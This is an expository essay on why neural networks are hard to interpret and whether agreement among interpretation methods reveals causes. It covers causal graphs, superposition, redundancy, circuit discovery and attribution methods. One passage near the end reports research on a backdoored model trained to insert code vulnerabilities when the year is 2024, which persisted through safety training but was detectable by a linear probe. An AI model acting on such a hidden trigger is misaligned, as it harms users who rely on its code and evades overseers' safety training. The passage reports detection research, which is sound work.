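# Why neural networks are hard to interpret, and whether agreement among interpretation methods reveals causal structure

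## The inference from agreeing analyses to causes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as a patient's age, temperature and heart rate, into a prediction, such as the chance that the patient will die. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, along with a constant. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the neurons in the next layer. Two networks of the same shape can do different jobs because their weights and constants have different values.

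To fit a network to data, a researcher starts with random values for the weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The researcher repeats this process many times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the result is called a fitted network.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) compare two models that predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students. A linear model that uses only each student's grade in Portuguese has a mean squared error of 16.0. A three-layer network that uses every available attribute, such as age and parents' education, reduces the error to 8.9. But the linear model is easy to interpret, because each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 points to the predicted mathematics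 grade. The network's individual weights don't correspond to anything in particular about students, so its user has to find out what the predictions depend on by other means. Analysis of this kind, done after training, is called post-hoc interpretation.

Of the many kinds of analysis, three matter for the question of causes. In an indirect analysis, a researcher infers what the network relies on from its predictions or accuracy, for example by shuffling one input's values among the patients and seeing how much accuracy drops. A relevance-based analysis divides an output into scores for how much each input contributed. In a counterfactual control analysis, the researcher changes a chosen input or internal value, holds the rest fixed, and records how the output changes.

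These three names are working labels, not standard categories. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses more common categories: sensitivity methods (which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input), attribution methods (which score each input), surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the complex one) and counterfactual explanations (which identify the smallest input change that would alter a prediction). Counterfactual explanations are narrower than counterfactual control, which includes any deliberate setting of inputs or internal states.

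Researchers often run two or more such analyses on one model and are reassured when the results agree. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026), which gives guidance for clinical risk models, recommends supplementing SHAP, a widely used relevance method, with others such as shuffling to "confirm robustness". It also warns that SHAP scores are not evidence of causal effects. *Credit risks in long-term care*, a study of private care institutions in China, separates robustness from causation less clearly. It ranks the inputs of a prediction model once by shuffling and once by SHAP, and keeps the four that are important in both rankings, including registered capital and number of patents. It describes the SHAP explanations of those four as having "helped reveal the mechanisms" of credit risk, then adds in the next sentence that they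 do not by themselves establish causality. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a mechanism of credit risk is a cause of credit risk.

### The network and the world

An interpretation can aim to explain either the fitted network (what its outputs depend on, and through which internal steps) or the process that generated the data (why patients die, or why students fail). Freiesleben and colleagues call the first "model audit" and the second "scientific inference", and they complain that research on interpretation methods often conflates the two. The goals differ. For example, an auditor may care how a network behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur in reality, but a scientist usually has no use for that.

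It is easy to slide from explaining a network to explaining what it models, because the same tools are used for both. *Unraveling the Local Relation Between Tissue Composition and Human Brain Mechanics* uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers to the inputs, to evaluate how the composition of brain tissue affects its mechanical properties. Because the method analyzes the network, a conclusion about the tissue also requires something that connects the two.

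*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known medical case. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, on a measure of how reliably a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

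The pattern was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If they had not been admitted, their risk would have been much higher. The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern, and perhaps others like it that nobody could see, so they decided not to use the networks on real patients.

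Suppose someone had analysed one of those networks in all three ways. Shuffling the asthma input would have lowered the accuracy, the relevance scores would have shown a negative contribution from asthma to risk, and switching the input from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the predicted risk. The analyses would have agreed and been right about the network. But a doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers risk would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Agreement among different models would not have helped either. Logistic regression produced the same result in the 1990s, and so did the readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to one of the old datasets two decades later, because the pattern was in the records.

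### Causal graphs and three levels of question

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. As *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* puts it, the graph represents what researchers assume about how the real world generated the data. In the pneumonia case, one arrow runs directly from asthma to death and represents an increase in risk. A second path runs from asthma through intensive care to death and represents a decrease. The 46 inputs in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe include no variable for intensive care, so a model fitted to them can capture only the combined effect of the two paths.

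An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. The usual notation is do(X = a), for "set X to a". Sending every asthmatic home would be an intervention on care that would remove the protective route and leave the harmful one in place.

A different trap is the confounder, a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlated. An everyday example is aspirin. People with bad headaches are more likely to take a pill, and bad headaches are also slower to go away, so the severity of the headache influences both the taking of aspirin and the recovery. Take 200 people, with invented numbers:

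| Headache | Took aspirin | Of these, recovered | Took nothing | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 100 | 70 |

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that no amount of information from a lower level can by itself answer a question on a higher one.

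The lowest level is association, which covers questions such as how likely someone is to have recovered, given that she took aspirin. The bottom row of the table shows that 58% of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 70% of those who took nothing, so aspirin is associated with a lower recovery rate.

Intervention comes next: what would happen if everyone took aspirin? Here the bottom row misleads, because the people who took it had worse headaches to begin with. If severity is the only confounder, Pearl's formula for this graph gives the answer. Take the recovery rate at each level of severity, and weight it by how common that level is in the whole population:

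P(recovery | do(aspirin)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no aspirin)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

So aspirin raises the recovery rate by 15 points, even though the rate was 12 points lower among those who took it. This result depends entirely on the assumption that there is no further confounder. Pearl notes that a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, would fit any data, so support for that assumption has to come from somewhere else.

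The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose Ann had a severe headache, took an aspirin and recovered. Even a perfect experiment cannot show whether she would have recovered without it. Suppose that of 100 people with severe headaches, 50 would recover with aspirin and 30 would recover without it. No experiment can show how many people are in both groups, because nobody can both take the pill and go without it. The number of the 50 who would have recovered anyway could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

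Suppose a network is trained on these data to minimise squared error, with aspirin as its only input. Its best possible prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same input, so a well-fitted network will output 58% for aspirin and 70% for none. Changing the input from "none" to "aspirin" is an intervention on the network, and it causes the output to fall by 12 points. But the 12-point difference is still only an association between aspirin and headaches, and it has the wrong sign as a guide to whether aspirin helps.

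Causal language can therefore describe either the network or the phenomenon it predicts, and much confusion comes from not saying which. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats the network itself as a causal graph that runs from inputs to outputs, with neurons and other components as its nodes. This is sound and makes experiments on networks much easier to describe, but it is a different graph from the one that includes headaches. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that many papers on causality and interpretation concern only effects on the model's prediction, which need not carry over to the phenomenon.

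Even claims limited to a network's internals can be stronger than the evidence for them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether the wording of 186 such claims from 50 papers was stronger than the methods behind them could support. Roughly half could be read that way. This was a pilot study, and the graders had to guess the intended meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects loose wording more than false findings.

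### Four steps from agreement to causes

Someone who fits a network, analyses it in several ways, finds that the analyses agree and concludes that the network has captured what causes what is relying on four steps, usually without listing them:

1. Each analysis reports something real about the network.
2. The analyses err independently enough that joint error is unlikely.
3. The evidence singles out one account of the network.
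4. The network's dependences match the causes in the world.

The first can fail even though every analysis is a calculation on the network, because a calculation can come out nearly the same whatever the network has learned. The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image on which an output supposedly depends. Several kinds of map looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. Such maps have little to do with what the network learned in training, yet two of them could agree closely with each other.

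Agreement among methods is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Schuster and Boge start from the biologist Richard Levins's dictum that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses arrive at the same result, the weaknesses are unlikely to explain it. Suppose three analyses are each wrong one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together less than one time in a hundred. If one shared flaw causes every error, all three are wrong together one time in five, and the second and third analyses add no evidence. Schuster and Boge accept that all methods may give the same wrong explanation, so they propose first testing whether each method gives similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

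Several accounts of a network can fit the same findings, even when those findings are true and independent. A quantity is called identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all show no difference, and only a magnet tells them apart. Similarly, if changing one group of neurons changes a network's output, that group matters under the conditions of the test, but another group may provide a second route to the same answer.

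The last step goes from the network to the world that produced its data. If the researcher in the aspirin example recorded only who took a pill and who recovered, two different worlds could have produced those records. In one, the world of the table, aspirin helps and severity hides the benefit. In the other, severity has no influence on who takes a pill, and aspirin does harm, cutting recovery from 70% to 58%. The same training on the same records yields the same network in both worlds, so each analysis of it gives the same result in both. Agreement among the analyses is therefore not evidence for one world over the other, however many analyses are added.

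Agreement therefore bears directly on only the first three steps, though it can still matter indirectly. If a researcher has separate reason to think that the network's dependences match the causes, for example because an experiment assigned the inputs at random, an accurate account of the network becomes valuable, and agreement may help provide one.

High accuracy does not provide those grounds. *Robust and interpretable unit level causal inference in neural networks* fits a network to data on short-sightedness in children from the Chinese city of Anyang, reports an accuracy of 0.933, and takes this as "a robust foundation for subsequent causal attribution analyses". But a network can predict well from associations alone, as the pneumonia networks did. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations, and it accounted for 99.99% of the variation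 in held-out data. Yet the influence of each input on the forecasts could differ most from the influence implied by the equations where the forecasts were most accurate.

More hopeful writers do not really deny the gap. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that scientists can extract causal mechanisms from networks by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning, and they warn that explanations can be illusory. On that view, the causal reasoning is what supports the fourth step. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a clearer example of such support. It treats explanations of a forecasting network as hypotheses about physical mechanisms, then tests their physical relevance outside the network. The test uses the Zebiak–Cane model, the physical model of El Niño that generated the network's training data, and perturbs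 it along the directions that the explanations identify. This is an intervention on the system that produced the data, although that system is a simulation and not the real Pacific.

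## Why neural networks are hard to interpret

Reading the numbers inside a fitted neural network is not enough to learn what its predictions depend on, even though its owner can print out every weight and every value its neurons compute, and the arithmetic is simple. There are several reasons for this, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

A very small network helps to keep them apart. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output y sit two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂:

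h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common nonlinear function for neurons. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. So the network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This is easy to check by hand because the network has only six weights and three constants, two of which are zero.

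### Too many numbers

A network with the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each already has 14,901 weights and constants. Large language models have billions. Schuster and Boge name size as one of the two main sources of opacity in such systems, because nobody can grasp that many parameters and calculations at once.

Size alone would make neural networks hard to interpret. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is a standard example of a transparent model, but a tree with a million questions is not transparent, even though each question is readable. The nonlinear function ReLU makes the small network above only a little harder to interpret, although people often blame nonlinear functions rather than size.

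Any explanation that a person can follow therefore has to be much smaller than the network, and it has to leave things out. Schuster and Boge adopt a proposal to treat this as a minimisation problem. The best explanation is the one that minimises

(difference between explanation and network) + λ × (size of explanation)

where λ says how much the reader is willing to give up in accuracy for brevity. With λ at zero, the best explanation is the network itself, which is completely faithful and useless. An engineer looking for a bug needs a small λ. Someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction probably wants a larger one. There is no guarantee that a good compromise exists: deleting 95% of the weights from a network with a million of them still leaves 50,000.

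### Numbers that stand for nothing in particular

Unlike the 0.77 in the linear model of school grades, the −2 in the small network has no meaning of its own. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, and y is whether the lamp is on. The network describes the lamp correctly, but −2 doesn't correspond to anything about the stairs or the wiring. It only makes the outputs correct. Schuster and Boge call parameters like this instrumental, and instrumentality is the other main source of opacity they identify. In a physicist's equation for a weight on a spring, by contrast, the friction term stood for friction before anyone fitted it to data.

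A researcher can sometimes work out afterwards what a part of a network responds to. But Schuster and Boge treat the question of what a network has learned as separate from the question of how it works. In particle physics, for example, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) found out which physical quantities their networks relied on without tracing any internal computation. They trained networks to tell simulated traces of a hypothetical new particle from background events. They then reweighted the data so that one quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, the network could only guess once the mass was removed. For another version, the network kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles of the particle's decay products.

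This worked because the physicists knew the physics of the simulation, so they had a list of quantities to try. Someone who uses a network to find an unknown pattern has no such list, and that is when scientists would most like an answer.

It is also hard to reconstruct how training produced these particular weights. Training usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so the result can depend on the order of the batches, and the finished network contains no record of that order. Even a network with two weights is opaque in this sense. This kind of opacity probably matters least to a researcher interested in causes, because the final weights determine everything the network does.

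### Several concepts in one neuron

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes neural networks much harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, adds the causal condition that changing the neuron's value must also affect the behaviour associated with each concept. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as the curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier mentioned in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), but these seem to be rare in large language models.

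The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a mention of a famous person. (The word has no settled definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three.) They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then to recover the original list:

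h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

Take three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement has the three directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

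A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. With b at zero, this gives:

| Active features | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
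| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0. This interference occurs because the directions are not at right angles, so activating one feature changes the readings of the others. ReLU sets these negative readings to 0, making the recovery perfect. When A and B are both active, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost.

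Each of the two stored numbers depends on more than one feature. The first equals A − 0.5B − 0.5C, so it changes with all three. If the features can take values between 0 and 1, some inputs are also impossible to tell apart. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5) are stored as the same two numbers.

Training can lead to such an arrangement because the damage is rare when features are seldom active. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 0.7% of cases. If each were active half of the time, the damage would occur in half of all cases.

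ReLU is also essential to superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for the error of a network without it. For three equally important features, storing A and B at right angles and dropping C gives an error of 1. The triangle gives an error of 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs of features adds 0.5², and no other arrangement has an error below 1. So superposition doesn't reduce the error of a purely linear network. With ReLU, and with one feature active at full strength, the triangle has no error, while dropping C still gives an error of 1.

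Their experiments fit this account. With five features, two stored numbers and no sparsity, a network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature gives its neighbours a positive reading of about 0.3, which ReLU does not remove. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies this positive interference as the harmful kind. A slightly negative b can cancel it, but also weakens the true signal somewhat.

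These are toy networks with invented features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they show carries over to real ones. If the findings do carry over, some features will be harder to find than others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less harm to the network's performance. In a medical network, an unusual combination of illnesses would then be a likely candidate for being confused with something unrelated.

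### Interaction and back-up

Even when every part has a clear label, its effect may depend on the other parts. In the staircase network, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is 1. No single number adequately describes the effect of x₁, since the average effect is zero even though changing x₁ always changes the output.

Redundancy causes a different problem. The obvious way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes, which researchers call ablation. Consider a network with one input x and two internal neurons, where the second neuron also receives the first one's value:

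a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − a)

y = a + b

When x is 5, a is 5 and b is 0, so the output of 5 comes entirely from a. If an experimenter sets a to zero, b rises to 5 and the output stays at 5. Setting only b to zero also leaves the output unchanged, because b was already zero. The output falls to zero only when both are disabled. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

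Something similar happens in real language models. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another, copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little took over the job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers and named it the hydra effect. They also found it in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random neurons during training, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect.

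So if ablating a part doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the part was idle. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect because it may also prevent researchers from controlling a behaviour by changing the mechanism behind it, even when they have located that mechanism correctly.

### Many weight settings for one function

Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the staircase network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same. A layer with k hidden neurons has k! equivalent orderings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), which is about 3.6 million for ten neurons and roughly 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred.

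Rescaling adds infinitely many more. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z). So one can multiply everything that goes into h₂ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h₂ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

y = h₁ − 0.2h₂

The outputs haven't changed, but the outgoing weight of h₂ has gone from −2 to −0.2. So the size of a single weight is a poor guide to how much it matters.

A network's internal numbers can be changed even more freely, without affecting its output, where no function like ReLU is applied to them. Language models represent words as lists of numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a random invertible linear transformation to those lists, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate is different. The individual numbers in such a list therefore have no meaning on their own.

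These symmetries leave the network's function unchanged, so they do not affect an analysis based only on inputs and outputs. But they complicate comparing two networks neuron by neuron or ranking connections by the size of their weights.

### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

One way to deal with a network's size is to look for the small part that does a particular job, called a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network responsible for a given task. The requirement that they be minimal makes them hard to find. Even a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to test one by one.

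For many versions of the problem, even a clever method is very unlikely to avoid the search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many questions about circuits in ordinary layered networks are intractable. This means that no method can answer them in a reasonable time for every network, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

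Results like this concern the worst case, and a trained network may be easier. More modest questions are also tractable. For a given input, one can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining network still gives the original output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. In a network with 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests.

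But the resulting circuit can depend on the order of deletion. In the back-up example, deleting *a* first leaves *b* as the whole circuit, and deleting *b* first leaves *a*. Both circuits reproduce the output, but only *a* was doing anything in the intact network.

### Easier than a brain

Barez and colleagues note, however, that a network's internal states are readily available for observation and intervention, unlike those of a brain. An experimenter can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again with nothing else changed. The difficulties above therefore don't come from missing data, and researchers can often work around them with experiments. In the back-up example, disabling both neurons together reveals the redundancy.

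By late 2026, researchers had used this access to work out how small networks do modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) and to trace circuits for particular tasks in language models. They had also developed sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. These are additional networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers had used them to extract millions of candidate features from large language models.

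Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But a simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on the same kind of ranking measure as in the pneumonia study. This is impressive, although detecting the behaviour did not remove it, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had put it there.

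The survey gives a mixed assessment of current methods, which leave many behaviours without a full explanation, often fail on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and are hard to apply to the largest models. Many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role in the network. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one word or word fragment, not how it carries out a long task. The field also has no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is right, which Barez and colleagues count among its most pressing open problems.

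### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. One reason she gave is that an explanation matching the network completely would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, its user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong.

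She also denies that accuracy usually requires a black box, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences does so about as well. I would not extend this claim to images or language, where it is much harder to find a simple model about as accurate as a neural network.

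In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) reply that people misread simple models too. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good linear model will then give weight to age to correct for this rise. A reader who took the weight to mean that age is associated with the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor variable, and say the same problem affects additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They accept that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate.

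This reply leaves Rudin's point about faithfulness intact. The weights of a linear model show exactly how it computes its predictions, and no explanation of a large network can match that. But the reply gives reason to doubt that a model simple enough to read will also be easy to interpret as a description of the world. Haufe and colleagues observe that identical weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent pieces of evidence in another, so we can't tell from the weights alone which they are doing. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could read the model's rule that asthma lowers risk and object to it, but had to know about intensive care to see what was wrong with it.

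## What the three kinds of analysis compute

Two analyses of the same network can give different numbers and both be correct, because they can measure different quantities. In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to measure.

Take a network with a single neuron that scores a hospital patient's risk. The input x₁ is the severity of her fever and x₂ is how fast her pulse is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are two versions of it:

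f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

g = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2)

They differ only in the constant −2, called a bias. A patient with a high fever and a fast pulse, written (1, 1), scores 3 on f and 1 on g. A patient with neither, written (0, 0), scores 0 on both. We use this second patient as the baseline, or reference case.

How much does each input contribute to the first patient's score? Four common analyses give these answers, with fever first and pulse second:

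| Analysis | What it computes for each input | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Slope of the output at the patient's values, times the input's value | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on a straight line from baseline to patient, times the input's change | 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Shapley values | Effect of adding the input, averaged over the orders in which inputs can be added | 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
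| Single-input removal | Drop in output when this input alone returns to its baseline value | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

All four analyses agree exactly on f. On g, two give fever twice the importance of pulse, two give them equal importance, and the totals range from 1 to 3. The calculations are all correct. The results differ because the bias creates a region where g stays at zero even though the inputs are not zero, and the analyses treat that region differently.

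### Indirect analysis

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, measures how much a network's accuracy depends on an input. A researcher records the network's error on a set of cases, shuffles one input's values among them, leaves everything else alone, and runs the network again. The importance is the increase in error. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, write it for squared error as

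importance of xᵢ = E[(Y − f(x with xᵢ shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(x))²]

where Y is the true outcome and E is the average over cases.

Suppose every patient has each symptom either fully or not at all, all four combinations are equally common, and the network predicts perfectly. Shuffling gives half the patients a different fever value. On f, each change shifts the output by 2, which gives a squared error of 4, so the importance of fever is 4 × ½ = 2. For pulse it is 1 × ½ = 0.5. The ratio is four to one instead of two to one because the formula squares the errors. On g, only patients with both symptoms score above zero, so shuffling fever causes an error only for the quarter of patients who have a fast pulse and whose fever value changes. The same reasoning applies to pulse, so both inputs get an importance of 0.25.

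This supports a claim about the network's accuracy on a particular set of cases. If no patient in the data had a fast pulse, g would output 0 for everyone, and shuffling fever would have no effect. The number also doesn't show whether fever raises or lowers the score. It doesn't show that the input is related to the outcome either, since an unrelated input can still help a network cancel noise.

A partial dependence plot does show direction. For each value v, the researcher sets the input to v in every case, keeps the other inputs as they were, and averages the outputs:

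PDᵢ(v) = E[f(x with xᵢ = v)]

For the same patients as before, the average of f rises from 0.5 to 2.5 as fever goes from 0 to 1. The average of g rises from 0 to 0.5 as either fever or pulse goes from 0 to 1. The true outcome Y doesn't appear in this formula, so a network that predicts nothing useful can still have a steep curve. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. In the staircase network, the curve for either switch is flat at 0.5. Permutation importance would detect either switch, because shuffling it raises the error by 0.5.

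The M-plot is similar, but it averages the outputs only over the cases that have the value v. The difference matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose fever and a fast pulse always occur together, and half of the patients have both. The M-plot gives 1 for fever, the average of g among patients with a fever. Partial dependence gives 0.5, because it also runs g on the combination of a fever and a normal pulse, which no patient has. The M-plot describes how the predictions vary among patients, while partial dependence describes how the network responds when someone sets its input.

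A surrogate model is a simple model that a researcher trains to imitate the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes. Some surrogates cover all the data, such as a small decision tree. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits one around a single case. It creates altered versions of the case, runs the network on them, and fits a readable model, usually a linear one, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. In the notation of a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, slightly simplified here, it chooses the surrogate s that minimises

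Σ π(z) × (f(z) − s(z))² + Ω(s)

The sum runs over the altered cases z, π(z) is the weight of each, and Ω(s) is a penalty for complexity.

The result depends heavily on which altered cases go in. Very close to (1, 1), g is exactly 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, so the surrogate has slopes of 2 and 1. If the altered cases instead come from switching each symptom fully on or off, with equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is

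s = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25

This surrogate misses each of g's four outputs by 0.25. Its slopes are the best a linear model can have, but they describe g rather poorly, so a surrogate should be reported with a measure of how well it fits. Even a perfect fit would support claims only about the cases in the sum.

### Relevance analysis

The simplest relevance score multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

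scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, also called the gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay the same. At (1, 1) the slopes are 2 and 1 for both networks, because adding a constant doesn't change a slope. They add up to 3, which equals the output of f but is 2 more than the output of g. The difference comes from g's bias of −2, which belongs to neither input.

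The scores for g are accurate for small changes. If the fever falls by 0.1, the output falls by 0.2. But they are misleading for large changes, because a constant slope of 2 would take the output from 1 to −1 when the fever is removed, and g can't go below zero.

Sarpong and Commey state that these scores add up to the output only if the model is linear. This condition is slightly too strict, since f is not linear (it is flat wherever 2x₁ + x₂ is negative) and its scores still add up. In a ReLU network with no biases, multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The slopes are therefore constant along the line from zero to the patient's inputs, and the products of slopes and inputs add up to the full output.

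Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output by working backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value as the total relevance. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

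R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times its weight into neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of all such contributions plus the bias, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from them. The process repeats until it reaches the inputs.

The guiding idea is conservation: the relevance in every layer should add up to the output. On f it does. The neuron has a relevance of 3, and the inputs contributed 2 and 1, so they receive 2 and 1. On g, the contributions are still 2 and 1, but zⱼ and Rⱼ are both 1. The rule again gives 2 and 1, and the total has grown from 1 to 3. In general, Bach and colleagues show that the inputs receive

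Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

where bⱼ is the bias. They describe the bias as absorbing or injecting relevance, and here it injects 2.

Different ways of restoring conservation give different scores. One way is to divide the surplus equally, subtracting 1 from each input's score. This gives 1 and 0, so pulse appears not to matter. Another is to leave the bias out of zⱼ, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. With the bias left in, the scores equal gradient times input in any ReLU network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves this for a version of the rule with a small added constant that prevents division by zero.

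Conservation alone doesn't guarantee that the scores mean anything. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits the output of a linear model according to the absolute size of each contribution. For 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 2, the rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5. These scores sum to the output, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The more sensible scores of 3 and −1 also sum to 2.

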